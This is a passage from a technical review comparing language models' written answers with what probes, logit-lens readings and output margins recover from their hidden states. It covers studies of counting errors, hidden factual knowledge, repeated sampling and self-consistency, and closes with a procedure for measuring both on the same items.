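Counting is a convenient test because the prompt determines the answer and experimenters can vary the prompt freely. Three studies from 2026 find the correct count inside models that write a different number. Venkatesh, in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, attributes the error to a late block that overwrites the count. Garcia, in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, attributes it to a poor match between the direction that encodes the count and the rows of the output matrix. Khoshnoodi and Bargal, in *RepProbe*, find the count in the final state that the readout uses.

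| | Venkatesh | Garcia | Khoshnoodi and Bargal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Copies of a word in a list | Named things in a passage | Repeated actions in a video |
| Position of the reading | Last prompt token, every layer | Mentions of the counted thing and last prompt token, many layers | Last prompt token, mainly the final layer |
| Reader | Linear regression, 13 prompts | Linear regression, 800 prompts in the main intervention | Linear classifier, 1,000 clips |
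| Output | "8" or "14" for ten words in the three failing models | 7.2% correct in greedy text (Qwen3-8B) | Within one of the true count on 38% and 24% of real clips |
| Intervention | Disable the late block | Retrain nine output rows, or adapt attention | None |
| Models | Five, up to 7B | Mainly Qwen3-8B, with checks on others from 0.4B to 14B | Two 8B video models |

Venkatesh asked models to count ten copies of "apple" separated by spaces. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, Llama-3.2-3B answered 14, and two larger Qwen2.5 models answered correctly. In Llama-3.2-1B, the probe accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the count at every layer after the input embedding. The logit lens showed the top-ranked number changing to 8 inside the MLP (the part of a layer that processes each position separately) of layer 14 of 16.

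But before this block, the top number in the lens was 12 for every list length tested from 7 to 15. In the lens readings, the block replaced one wrong number with another, so only the probe supports the claim that the block overwrote a correct count. Disabling the block did not restore the correct answer at any length. The model still answered 8 for ten words and 16 for twelve and fifteen.

The evidence is better for Llama-3.2-3B. The lens gave 10 before the MLP of layer 26 and 14 after it, though it also gave 10 before the MLP for lists of eleven and twelve words. When Venkatesh replaced the MLP's output with its average over lists of different words, the margin moved towards the correct count at all six lengths tested. The model then answered correctly for nine and eleven words, but answered 11 for ten words and 13 for twelve. The MLP contributes to the error, but removing its effect does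 not make the model count reliably.

The probe may have detected the length of the prompt instead of the count. Its 13 prompts differed only in how many times the word appeared, and each additional word lengthened the prompt by the same amount, so a probe that measured length would score just as well. The failure is also narrow. Adding commas between the words fixed the answer in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and Llama-3.2-1B correctly counted ten copies of the digit 1.

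**Misaligned output rows.** Garcia varied passage length and the number of distracting animals separately from the count, and the probes again predicted more than 99% of the variation, which makes length a less likely explanation. Garcia then measured the cosine between the probe's direction and the output rows for number tokens, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. It averaged 0.016, about the same as for a random direction (0.013), compared with 0.115 for a probe that predicted the model's own next token.

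On this account, the state contains the count but the number tokens' logits barely respond to it. Garcia tried two repairs, and the results for counting in Qwen3-8B depend heavily on the measure:

| Model | Correct digit beats the other eight | Correct digit is the top token | Greedy text is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 13.7% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| Nine digit rows retrained | 60.7% | 60.3% | 0.0% |
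| Attention adapted | 96.0% | 91.7% | 83.1% |

In the second row, if the correct digit is the top token on 60% of prompts, greedy decoding must begin with it on those prompts. The 60.3% comes from a separate training run, in which the correct digit also had to score higher than the strongest non-digit token. With the ordinary repair, the model began its text with words such as "Let's see", so the new digit rows could not affect the output. Adapting attention means adding small trainable matrices to the weights that control how positions exchange information. The 83.1% is an average across counting and addition tasks, and on the entity-counting task alone the figure was 94.5% to 97.0%.

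Another test separates two faults that the repair addresses together. The rows for digits are shorter than most, which lowers the digits' logits. Multiplying these rows by 3 raised full-vocabulary accuracy from 0% to 26.5%, nearly the 26.8% that the model achieved in that test when restricted to digits. Longer rows let digits outscore other tokens but do not help the model choose the correct digit.

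The angle is weak evidence for the cause of the errors, because a near-zero cosine doesn't predict failure. On more natural prompts, Qwen3-8B wrote the correct count 88.7% of the time, even though the cosine was still only 0.015.

Garcia's logit-lens figures may also be unreliable. At layer 35, the last layer, the correct digit had a median rank of about 56,000 in the vocabulary. But Garcia also reports that the unmodified model ranked it between 9th and 93rd on average, depending on the digit. A correctly applied lens at the last layer reproduces the model's own ranking. Different prompts may explain some of the gap, but an extraction error could too. Normalizing twice is one such error, and when Ruscio and Thompson did it in the base version of Qwen3-8B, the top token was wrong on all 50 test records.

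Garcia found the same high probe accuracy and near-zero cosines in Pythia, Mistral and a larger Qwen3 model. The account does not extend to multi-step reasoning. On school maths problems, probes could not find the answer at the end of the question, so there was no hidden answer for a better readout to recover. The accuracy figures are also hard to compare with each other or with other studies, because greedy accuracy for unmodified Qwen3-8B ranged from 0.1% to 38.8% depending on the prompt format and token limit.

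Khoshnoodi and Bargal tested video models on clips with 1 to 20 repetitions of an action. They trained a classifier to predict the count from the state that the model uses to predict the first token of its answer. No source video supplied clips for both training and testing. On synthetic clips of simple shapes, the classifier was within one of the true count 91.4% of the time for Cosmos-Reason2-8B and 92.5% for Qwen3-VL-8B. The models' written answers were that close only 16.1% and 17.5% of the time. The gap was smaller on real exercise videos, at 50.3% for the classifier against 37.9% for the written answers with Cosmos, and 44.7% against 24.2% with Qwen.

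The synthetic clips all last four seconds, so the probe could not use duration to predict the count. On real clips, a predictor that used only duration did worse than the probe, and a probe with shuffled labels did no better than guessing. Certain numbers appeared disproportionately often in the written answers, such as 10, which made up 13.7% of them. A number's frequency in the answers had a correlation of 0.41 with the frequency of its word in ordinary text, which is similar to the frequency effect in PopQA.

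Khoshnoodi and Bargal argue that the failure must lie in the output pathway, because the readout is linear like the probe, so the probe has no advantage in computing power. But the probe does have an advantage in training, since it learned from 1,000 labelled clips to distinguish 20 counts, while the output matrix has to serve every kind of text. The result shows that the final state contains information about the count that the model's existing output rows do not express, but not that the model had computed a count. Even after the first layer, a probe on Cosmos-Reason2 had an average error of 2.91 repetitions on real clips, compared with 3.91 for the written answers and 2.49 for the final-layer probe.

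### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe can be perfectly accurate about a quantity that has no effect on the output. For example, a hidden state might have two coordinates, the first equal to the true count. If the output rows for all number tokens have a zero in the first position, those tokens' logits depend only on the second coordinate. A probe can read the count from the first coordinate, but changing that coordinate from 7 to 3 would not change any number's logit. Training the probe on shuffled labels would not expose the problem, because the state does contain the count. Khoshnoodi and Bargal acknowledge this limit and don't treat probe accuracy as evidence of ability.

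In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), probes on the last layer of seven models recovered the true count in 85% to 96% of the cases where the model answered wrongly. With permuted labels the figure was about 7%, and always guessing the most common true count gave 11% to 26%. The comparison within wrong answers matters because a probe that is nearly always right will often be right by coincidence when the model is wrong. These results do not establish that the output matrix uses the direction the probe found. The probes also failed on counts outside their training range, so they had not found a general scale for number.

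*The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) trained some probes on vision-language models to predict the true count and others to predict the model's answer. Accuracy for the true count levelled off in earlier layers, while accuracy for the model's answer peaked near the end, except in InternVL2-1B. This order is consistent with the model encoding the correct count first and selecting a wrong answer later, but also with the model computing its answer from something else without using the count.

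Garcia's repairs do not answer the objection, because retraining output rows creates a new decoder, much as training a probe does. A direct test is to change the quantity that the probe decodes and check whether the model's answer changes accordingly.

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, tested six open-weights models of 20 to 120 billion parameters on counting identical items in a sequence. A linear readout from early layers at the last prompt token, rounded to a whole number, matched the true count 69% to 96% of the time. When they moved the state along the readout's direction to represent a different count, the answer stayed the same at essentially every layer they tested, in every model.

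When Dai and Fan copied the entire final-layer state from a prompt with a different count, the model produced the first token of that prompt's answer, even when they reset the readable count to its original value. Copying only the readable count never had this effect. At the last prompt token, these models' answers therefore depended on parts of the state other than the readable count.

Dai and Fan's results also conflict with the idea that a model's layers still contain the exact count when the model fails. Each model counted well up to a certain length and then failed abruptly. Beyond that length, no readout gave the exact count. The early-layer readout still rose with the true count, though more slowly, and the last-layer readout fell as the true count rose. The disagreement with *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* may come from how the probes were fitted. Dai and Fan fitted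 theirs on lengths the models could count and applied them to longer ones, while the other study's probes worked only within the range they were fitted on.

The objection is weaker at some positions before the last prompt token. When Dai and Fan shifted the count direction at the positions of the items, halfway through the network, the answer changed in three of the six models. In those three models, the readable count at the item positions therefore seems to affect the answer.

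The objection also applies less to the logit lens than to a trained probe, because the lens reads along the output matrix's own directions. In failures where the lens could read the correct token, Ruscio and Thompson removed that token's direction at the layer where the reading was strongest. The final margin fell by 1.4 to 3.5 logits in the eight models, while removing the same amount along a random direction changed it by less than 0.1. Some of this fall is expected even if no later layer uses the information, because each layer adds to the hidden state, and anything removed in the middle is still missing at the end unless a later layer puts it back.

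## Repeated sampling and written reasoning

Most of the failures discussed so far come from one greedy answer per question. When a model samples its answers instead, the correct one may turn up among many wrong ones. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question with probability 5%. A single sample will be wrong 95% of the time, so one wrong sample is weak evidence that the model lacks the answer. If each sample is correct with probability $p$, the chance of at least one correct answer in $k$ independent samples is

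$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.05$ and $k = 20$, this is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%.

### Four ways to count correct answers

Researchers use four measures that can give very different results on the same questions. Greedy accuracy grades one greedily decoded answer per question. Average sampled accuracy is the chance that a single random sample is correct. Majority vote grades the most common answer among several samples. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is correct.

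Suppose a model answers 27 + 15 with "42" 40% of the time and "32" 60% of the time, and each number is one token. The pairwise margin of 42 over 32 is $\log(0.4/0.6) = -0.41$.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | Wrong |
| Average sampled accuracy | 40% |
| Majority vote of 3 samples | 35% |
| Majority vote of 63 samples | 5% |
| At least one correct in 3 samples | 78% |

As the number of samples grows, a majority vote settles on the most probable answer, so it lowers this model's accuracy. In contrast, pass@k can only rise with more samples, even for a model that guesses. Random guessing among four options produces at least one correct answer in 20 samples 99.7% of the time, so a high pass@k on a multiple-choice test is not evidence of knowledge.

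If $c$ of $n$ samples are correct, the standard unbiased estimate of pass@k is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

This is the share of all possible groups of $k$ samples that contain at least one correct answer. With 5 correct answers in 100 samples, the estimate for $k = 20$ is 68%. Putting the observed 5% into the simpler formula gives 64%, and that method underestimates pass@k on average. If none of 1,000 samples is correct, a researcher can conclude with 95% confidence only that the probability of a correct answer is below about 0.3%.

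### Ranking answers that a model does not generate

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, drew 1,000 samples for each of about 1,700 questions. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a record label or a book's author, which are hard to guess. A language model graded the answers against the true one. All four measures are available for three models:

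| Measure | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy accuracy | 22.1% | 18.8% | 22.7% |
| Average sampled accuracy | 16.4% | 12.3% | 11.3% |
| Majority vote | 23.7% | 19.7% | 22.6% |
| At least one correct in 1,000 | 44.2% | 38.9% | 49.8% |

When sampled repeatedly, the models produced a correct answer at least once on about twice as many questions as they answered correctly with greedy decoding. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that some of those answers may be lucky guesses.

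To separate knowledge from luck, the study defines knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. Let $A$ be the set of correct answers to question $q$, including different wordings, and $B$ a set of plausible wrong answers. A scorer $S$ gives each answer a number. The model's knowledge of the answer, according to that scorer, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

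$$K_q = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{b \in B} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,b)\big]$$

A score of 1, called full knowledge in the study, means that every correct answer outranks every wrong one. The definition also averages over different wordings of the question, but the experiment used only one wording to save computation.

The study compares external scorers, which use only the model's output probabilities, with an internal scorer, which can use hidden states. It tested three external scorers:

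- The probability that the model generates the answer.
- The same probability adjusted for the answer's length.
- The probability of "True" when the prompt shows the model the answer and asks whether it is correct.

With the first scorer, a correct answer outranks a wrong one exactly when its sequence margin is positive, so $K_q$ is the share of pairs with a positive sequence margin.

The internal scorer is a linear probe that reads the model's hidden state after the model has processed the question and a candidate answer. Gekhman and colleagues trained it mostly on questions that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding. For each question, they used the greedy answer as the correct example and a wrong answer sampled at high temperature as the incorrect one. The people, products and other entities in the training questions did not appear in the test questions, so the probe could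 not learn the test facts during training.

In the study, a model has hidden knowledge if its internal scorer (the probe) ranks answers significantly better than the best external scorer. The probe did better for all three models on all four types of question. The relative gap averaged 40%, as between scores of 0.50 and 0.70. It was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama. In a smaller experiment with 200 samples per question, Qwen3-32B had a gap of 12.5%.

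The size of the gap depends on the external scorers. The "True" probability was the best of the three scorers in every test, and it accounts for Llama's small gap. Llama's gap was considerably larger against the two scorers based on generating the answer. A better external scorer than those tested could shrink the gaps further, and a better probe could widen them.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, so the sequence margin for "Volvo" was about −4.1. "Volvo Buses", also correct, had a probability near zero and did not appear in 1,000 samples. Pairing each of these two correct answers with each of four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Generation probability ranked three pairs correctly, the "True" probability five, and the probe all eight. The probe gave its top answer,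 "Volvo Buses", a score of only 0.465, so it ranked the answers correctly without classifying any as correct.

On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues then added the true answer to the candidates by hand. On 9% of all questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer even though the model had never generated it. The figure was 7.2% when they also required the model to give the true answer a probability below 1%. The probe cannot merely have learned to favour probable answers, because it would then have ranked these answers low.

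The probe could identify these answers only because the researchers supplied them. Using it to choose only among the sampled answers raised average accuracy from 21.2% with greedy decoding to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when the researchers added the true answer to the list, but this requires already knowing the answer.

The study counts generation probability as external, so it defines hidden knowledge as what the trained probe ranks correctly beyond what that probability and the other external scorers can. It therefore does not directly concern logit margins. If an answer never appeared in 1,000 samples, its sequence margin against any frequently sampled wrong answer is almost certainly negative. The probe could still decode the correct answer, although the output distribution did not favour it.

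### Later tests of hidden knowledge

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already present in the output logits. They gave models a list of premises and a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and a single change in meaning had made each of the others invalid. Qwen3-0.6B answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%.

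The logit of "YES" minus the logit of "NO" was positive on every question but usually larger for valid conclusions. This margin ranked valid above invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887, compared with 0.964 for a probe. The margin's average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the output did not show this difference because of the model's preference for "YES". When Villuri and colleagues replaced the threshold of zero with one fitted on other logical structures, accuracy rose to 81.0%. In the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions, the probe's AUC was only 0.010 and 0.008 higher than the margin's.

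A fixed preference for "YES" cannot explain the gaps in *Inside-Out*, because $K_q$ compares two answers to the same question and adding the same amount to both margins does not change their order. Villuri and colleagues compared the probe with the margin only on yes-or-no verification, and *Inside-Out* had already included a score similar to the margin among its external scores. When models wrote the conclusions themselves, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. Their results show that a probe must outperform both the margin's ranking and the written answers before it is evidence of information missing from the logits.

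The probe's advantage was also larger on one of their other tasks, in which Qwen3-0.6B had to check where an ant ended up after two or three moves on a grid. The margin's AUC was 0.587 and the probe's was 0.704. With four to six moves, both were close to chance. Part of the signal in the logic task came from the conclusions themselves, since a probe still reached 0.817 when the premises were missing from the prompt. In the ant task, a probe that saw only the proposed position was at chance.

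Other studies disagree on whether hidden states show that an answer is correct. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) reviews studies in which probes could predict whether an answer was correct, and one in which the hidden states behind some wrong answers looked the same as those behind correct ones.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested whether models had stored 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, without reading any hidden states. They counted a fact as encoded if the model, given the text preceding it, usually either completed the fact correctly or answered a question correctly. They counted a fact as known only if the model usually answered all four ordinary questions about it correctly, including two that asked for the relation in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% without written reasoning.

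These definitions produce a gap even without any special difficulty in recall, because encoding requires success on at least one of two prompts and knowledge requires success on all four. If a model had an independent 80% chance of passing each prompt, it would encode 96% of the facts and know 41%. In the study, models also answered reversed questions less well than direct ones, but recognised the correct answer equally well for both kinds when the questions were multiple-choice. The unequal requirements do not explain this result.

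Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit on simple factual questions. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off, and measured pass@k for up to 100 samples. The gap in pass@k between the two settings persisted and often widened as $k$ increased. On one set of questions, reasoning nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's pass@k at some values of $k$. If reasoning only made fairly likely answers more likely, enough samples without reasoning should have largely closed the gap.

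Part of the benefit did not depend on the content of the reasoning. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, single-sample accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. A single copy of the phrase helped less, so the extra computation mattered, as it did with the filler tokens in Brauer and colleagues' experiments. The repeated phrase never helped as much as real reasoning, and most of the remaining benefit came from related facts in the reasoning. A short list of those facts, without statements that gave away the answer, recovered most of the improvement in pass@k even with reasoning switched off.

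### Margins after written reasoning

When a model writes reasoning before its answer, the margin at the answer position depends on that text. Let $x$ be the question, $r$ a reasoning text and $y$ the final answer. The probability of the answer is an average over all the reasoning texts the model might write:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, r)$$

Suppose that 30% of a model's reasoning texts for 27 + 15 conclude that the answer is 42, and 70% conclude that it is 32. The model's final answer matches the text's conclusion 99.9% of the time and is the other number the remaining 0.1%. The margin of 42 over 32 is then +6.9 after a text that concludes 42 and −6.9 after one that concludes 32. The margin is large in both cases because the model reliably copies the text's conclusion, but it answers correctly only about 30% of the time.

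To recover the 30%, a researcher has to sample many reasoning texts and average the probability of the correct answer across them. Averaging the margins instead gives about −2.8, which corresponds to a probability of 6%.

The prompt affects what reasoning a model writes. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised GPT-OSS-20B's scores on two sets of factual questions by 1.1% and 1.3%, even though the model already wrote reasoning before answering.

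A margin measured at the start of the response has a different problem, because the first token usually just opens the reasoning. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* forced models to begin with different tokens, and this affected the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as little as that of Gemma4-31B. Qwen's most probable and twentieth most probable first tokens differed by about 10.8 in log-probability, but the model solved 87.69% of the problems when it began with the most probable token and 85.41% when it began with the twentieth. These tokens were openings such as "First" or "Let", so their probabilities were of little use for predicting whether the model would solve the problem.

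### Confident answers that disagree

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured margins at the end of the reasoning. In self-consistency, the model writes several reasoning texts and returns the most common final answer. The study drew 64 samples for each of the 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions in GPQA Diamond.

Voting over 64 samples was less likely than a single sample to give the correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a few questions improved by as much as 66 percentage points for Qwen and 70 for Llama. Llama's results are weaker evidence because its accuracy was close to the 25% expected from random guessing.

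Agreement between samples was also a poor guide to correctness. When at least 75% of a model's samples gave the same answer, that answer was correct 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% of the time for Llama.

Bahuguna then measured margins in a new set of 64 samples per question from Qwen. The margin was the log-probability of the letter the model wrote minus that of the most probable other letter. Unlike the margins elsewhere in this reference, it doesn't compare a correct answer with a wrong one, so it can be large and positive when the answer is wrong.

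On 69 questions kept aside for this test, Bahuguna looked at samples that disagreed with the most common answer. The typical margin was at least 20.4, which makes the chosen letter hundreds of millions of times as probable as the next. Because the model's answers to the same question often contradicted each other despite these large margins, Bahuguna infers that the variation comes mostly from the reasoning texts, as in the example with 42 and 32. Bahuguna did not observe when each text reached an answer.

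When samples from all the questions were combined, the margin carried some information, exceeding 10 in 82.0% of correct samples and 76.2% of incorrect ones. But when Bahuguna compared correct and incorrect samples for the same question, the share above 10 was 1.4 percentage points lower for the correct ones (95% interval −5.0 to +2.1). Large margins were therefore slightly more common on questions the model tended to get right, but there was no sign that they helped identify the correct answer among conflicting samples. This result comes from one model, and a planned replication on a second could not be evaluated.

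Averaging uncertainty over the whole response did not solve the problem. The responses averaged 602 tokens, only one of which was the answer letter, so the averaged uncertainty almost entirely measured how predictable the prose was. The reasoning itself may contain a better signal. Bahuguna describes experiments in which Iwase and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning texts short and had the model write the rest again. In all 20 combinations of model and test, the model reached its original answer again more often when that answer was correct than when it was wrong.

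### Reading the answer before the reasoning ends

A model might also settle on an answer before it writes any reasoning. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, tested for this using short arithmetic problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". They trained a separate linear probe for each layer and token position to predict the value of each variable, then tested the probes on different calculations from those used in training.

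In nine models, the best probe at any position before the reasoning identified the final answer 17.8% to 26.0% of the time, compared with 93.2% to 100% during the reasoning. Before the reasoning, the best probe identified the intermediate value, B, more often, 28.9% to 67.4% of the time. Kudo and colleagues also changed hidden states after the model had written its reasoning. Changes at the reasoning positions could alter the final answer, but changes at the original problem's positions did not. On these problems, the models seem to have worked out the answer as they wrote.

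Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* studied large reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, and found that their final answers could be predicted earlier in the reasoning when the questions were easier. It predicted the answers in three ways: using probes to read the hidden states, inserting a prompt that forced the model to answer immediately, and having a second language model guess the answer from the reasoning so far.

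On MMLU, where many questions mainly require recall, the probes and forced answers often predicted the final answer from the start of the reasoning, well before the second model could infer it from the text. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved gradually. This difference is consistent with Kudo and colleagues' result, since their problems also required several steps.

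The best probes combined information from many token positions and averaged 87.98% accuracy across the reasoning on MMLU. Probes that read a single token reached at most 31.85%, compared with 25% for guessing. When Goodfire stopped DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's answer, it saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 96.7% of the original accuracy, so the rest of the reasoning was usually not needed to reach the same result.

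These probes learned to predict the model's own final answer, whether or not it was correct. If the model answers B and the correct answer is C, a probe that predicts B early counts as successful. High probe accuracy therefore does not show that the model had the correct answer and then lost it while reasoning. Testing that would require scoring the correct answer at several points in the same reasoning text.

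## How to compare margins and generated answers on the same items

Many of the disagreements in earlier sections arose because the margin and the generated answer came from different prompts, positions or tokens. A researcher can rule out most of these causes by taking both measurements on the same items and checking each step before starting the next.

### The procedure

1. **Fix the items and the prompt.** Both measures need the same prompt, including any chat template or forced prefix, and the rules for excluding items should exist before any scores do. The answer key needs checking too. For Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026), in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, the first two authors rated a quarter of 1,448 sentence pairs without seeing the key. Both disagreed with it on four pairs, all about two near-synonyms for "probably", so they dropped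 that group under a rule they had set beforehand.

2. **Verify where the answer begins.** A short trial run shows which tokens the model actually opens with. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, found that Audio-Flamingo-3 always answered with tokens that join a parenthesis to the letter, such as "(A". A script that scored the bare letter "A" would have scored a token the model never emits. Ruscio and Thompson tokenize the prompt and the answer together, because an answer tokenized alone may start with a different token.

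3. **Score the full vocabulary and the chosen foils.** All the scores should come from one run of the model, and the researcher should save the top token as well as the correct one and the foils. Invalid numbers need an explicit check. On the hardware that Babarytskyi and colleagues used, three models returned "not a number" for every sentence in 16-bit arithmetic. A program that only asked whether one score exceeded another would have marked every item wrong.

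4. **Generate under stated settings.** These include the decoding rule, temperature, token limit, stop condition, number format and batch size. Greedy decoding from the same prompt is the natural first choice, since the full-vocabulary margin predicts its first token. Repeated sampling can come afterwards as a separate measure.

5. **Grade the complete text.** Wrong answers, incomplete answers, refusals, failed parses and answers cut off by the token limit need separate counts. The grading standard also matters. When Zhou and colleagues hid outdated passages from Qwen3-32B, the share of answers that included all the details the source supported fell from 55.4% to 45.7%. Agreement of the same answers with short reference answers rose by 2.2 points, a change that could be chance.

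6. **Inspect each disagreement.** With greedy decoding, the first thing to check is whether the correct token ranked first in the vocabulary. If it did not, the token that beat it may be an opening word, another wording of the answer or a third answer. If it ranked first but the text begins differently, the two measurements did not come from equivalent runs. If the text begins correctly, the fault lies in a later token, the stop token or the grader.

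The last step can reveal failures that need different remedies. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment with durations and other quantities, 198 answers were lost even though the margin favoured the correct value. Of these, 95 had a wrong, vague or missing unit. In the other 103, the model gave a complete correct answer but then failed to stop. A fall in the correct answer's probability flagged 86 of the 95 unit errors but only one of the 103 stopping failures. It also flagged 41% of the answers that remained correct.

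Each measurement supports a limited claim:

| Measurement | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Positive pairwise margin | The output distribution favours the correct token over this foil |
| Positive full-vocabulary margin | Greedy decoding emits the correct token next |
| Text graded correct | The model writes the answer under these settings |
| Accurate fitted reader on new items | This kind of reader can decode the answer |
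| Answer changes after an edit to the state | The edited part of the state can affect the answer |

Lettered options also need to be presented in both orders. Babarytskyi and colleagues showed 19 models pairs of Ukrainian sentences, one correct and one incorrect, labelled A and B, and compared the two letters' log-probabilities. Ten models nearly always favoured one letter, whichever sentence it labelled, so they chose the same sentence in both orders on fewer than 5% of pairs.

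Gemma-3-12b, without instruction training, chose consistently on only 19% of pairs but scored 84.6% when the study averaged its margins over the two orders. Babarytskyi and colleagues attribute this high score to the model's preference for a letter, but a constant preference should cancel in the average, as it does in a role swap. The 84.6% is therefore evidence that the sentences moved the logits in the right direction, although the model's choice still usually depended on the order.

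### Four readings of one answer

Peng and Nuchged compared four readings taken at the same answer position. They asked five speech models to classify the speaker's emotion in audio clips as happy, sad, angry or neutral. The dataset had 4,900 clips from 91 speakers in the CREMA-D collection and 10,073 clips from 10 speakers in VESUS. They paired each clip with four prompts, which rotated the emotions through the letters A to D.

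The four accuracies are:

- $A_{\text{gen}}$, from the greedily generated answer, with any answer in the wrong format counted as an error.
- $A_{\text{opt}}$, from the option letter with the highest logit.
- $A_{\text{aff}}$, from a fitted rule that sees only the differences between the four option logits.
- $A_{\text{state}}$, from a fitted linear reader of the whole final hidden state.

The fitted option rule can correct a model's systematic preference for one option. Suppose a model always gives "happy" 2 logits too many, and a sad clip gets 9 for "happy", 8 for "sad" and 5 for each of the other two options. The highest logit gives the wrong answer, but a rule that subtracts 2 from "happy" gives the right one. The rule can also reweight the differences between logits, but it cannot use information in the hidden state that doesn't affect those differences.

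Adding and subtracting the two middle accuracies splits the distance between the first and the last:

$$A_{\text{state}} - A_{\text{gen}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{opt}} - A_{\text{gen}})}_{\text{endpoint gap}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{aff}} - A_{\text{opt}})}_{\text{decision-rule gap}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{state}} - A_{\text{aff}})}_{\text{readout-coverage gap}}$$

The sum is exact because $A_{\text{opt}}$ and $A_{\text{aff}}$ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. It would hold for any four accuracies, so it does not by itself establish why a model failed. It also describes only totals, so the state reader may be wrong on some clips that the model answered correctly, even though the reader is right more often overall.

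The endpoint gap was zero to three decimal places in all ten combinations of model and collection, so the table leaves out $A_{\text{opt}}$.

| Model | Clips | Generated | Fitted option rule | State reader | Decision-rule gap | Coverage gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | CREMA-D | 0.906 | 0.943 | 0.949 | 0.037 | 0.006 |
| Qwen2-Audio | CREMA-D | 0.703 | 0.900 | 0.959 | 0.197 | 0.060 |
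| Audio-Flamingo-3 | VESUS | 0.567 | 0.634 | 0.696 | 0.067 | 0.062 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | CREMA-D | 0.527 | 0.733 | 0.871 | 0.207 | 0.138 |
| Kimi-Audio | CREMA-D | 0.399 | 0.585 | 0.857 | 0.186 | 0.272 |
| Kimi-Audio | VESUS | 0.370 | 0.410 | 0.668 | 0.040 | 0.258 |
| Qwen2-Audio | VESUS | 0.368 | 0.436 | 0.603 | 0.068 | 0.167 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | VESUS | 0.359 | 0.430 | 0.629 | 0.071 | 0.199 |
| Phi-4-MM | CREMA-D | 0.279 | 0.354 | 0.722 | 0.075 | 0.368 |
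| Phi-4-MM | VESUS | 0.259 | 0.286 | 0.566 | 0.026 | 0.280 |

Generated accuracy averages 0.474 and the state reader averages 0.752. About a third of the 0.278 difference is decision-rule gap and the rest is coverage gap. The models wrote the option that their final logits favoured, so the whole difference is between the models' own answers and those of the trained readers.

Phi-4-MM on CREMA-D has the largest coverage gap. Its generated accuracy of 0.279 is barely above the 0.259 it would get by always naming the most common emotion. The fitted option rule reaches 0.354 and the state reader reaches 0.722, so correcting the option logits could recover at most a small part of the loss.

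The coverage gap inherently favors the state reader, which receives thousands of inputs while the option rule receives three. Peng and Nuchged tried a more flexible, nonlinear rule on the three logit differences, but the state reader still did better in every condition. They also tuned both readers in the same way, which changed the gap by at most 0.016. Neither test removes the difference in the number of inputs, so they call the result a performance gap.

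The reader may also be partly detecting acoustic properties simpler than emotion. On CREMA-D, a classifier that used only ten acoustic measurements of each clip, such as duration, pitch and loudness, scored 0.640 without a language model. Peng and Nuchged also found three directions in each model's hidden state, outside those of the option letters, from which a classifier could predict emotion. For Phi-4-MM on CREMA-D, this classifier scored 0.668. After they removed everything that twenty acoustic measurements could predict, it scored 0.347, where chance is 0.25. Most other conditions kept considerably more of their score, and making all the clips equally loud had little effect in any of them.

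### Correcting the logits without labels

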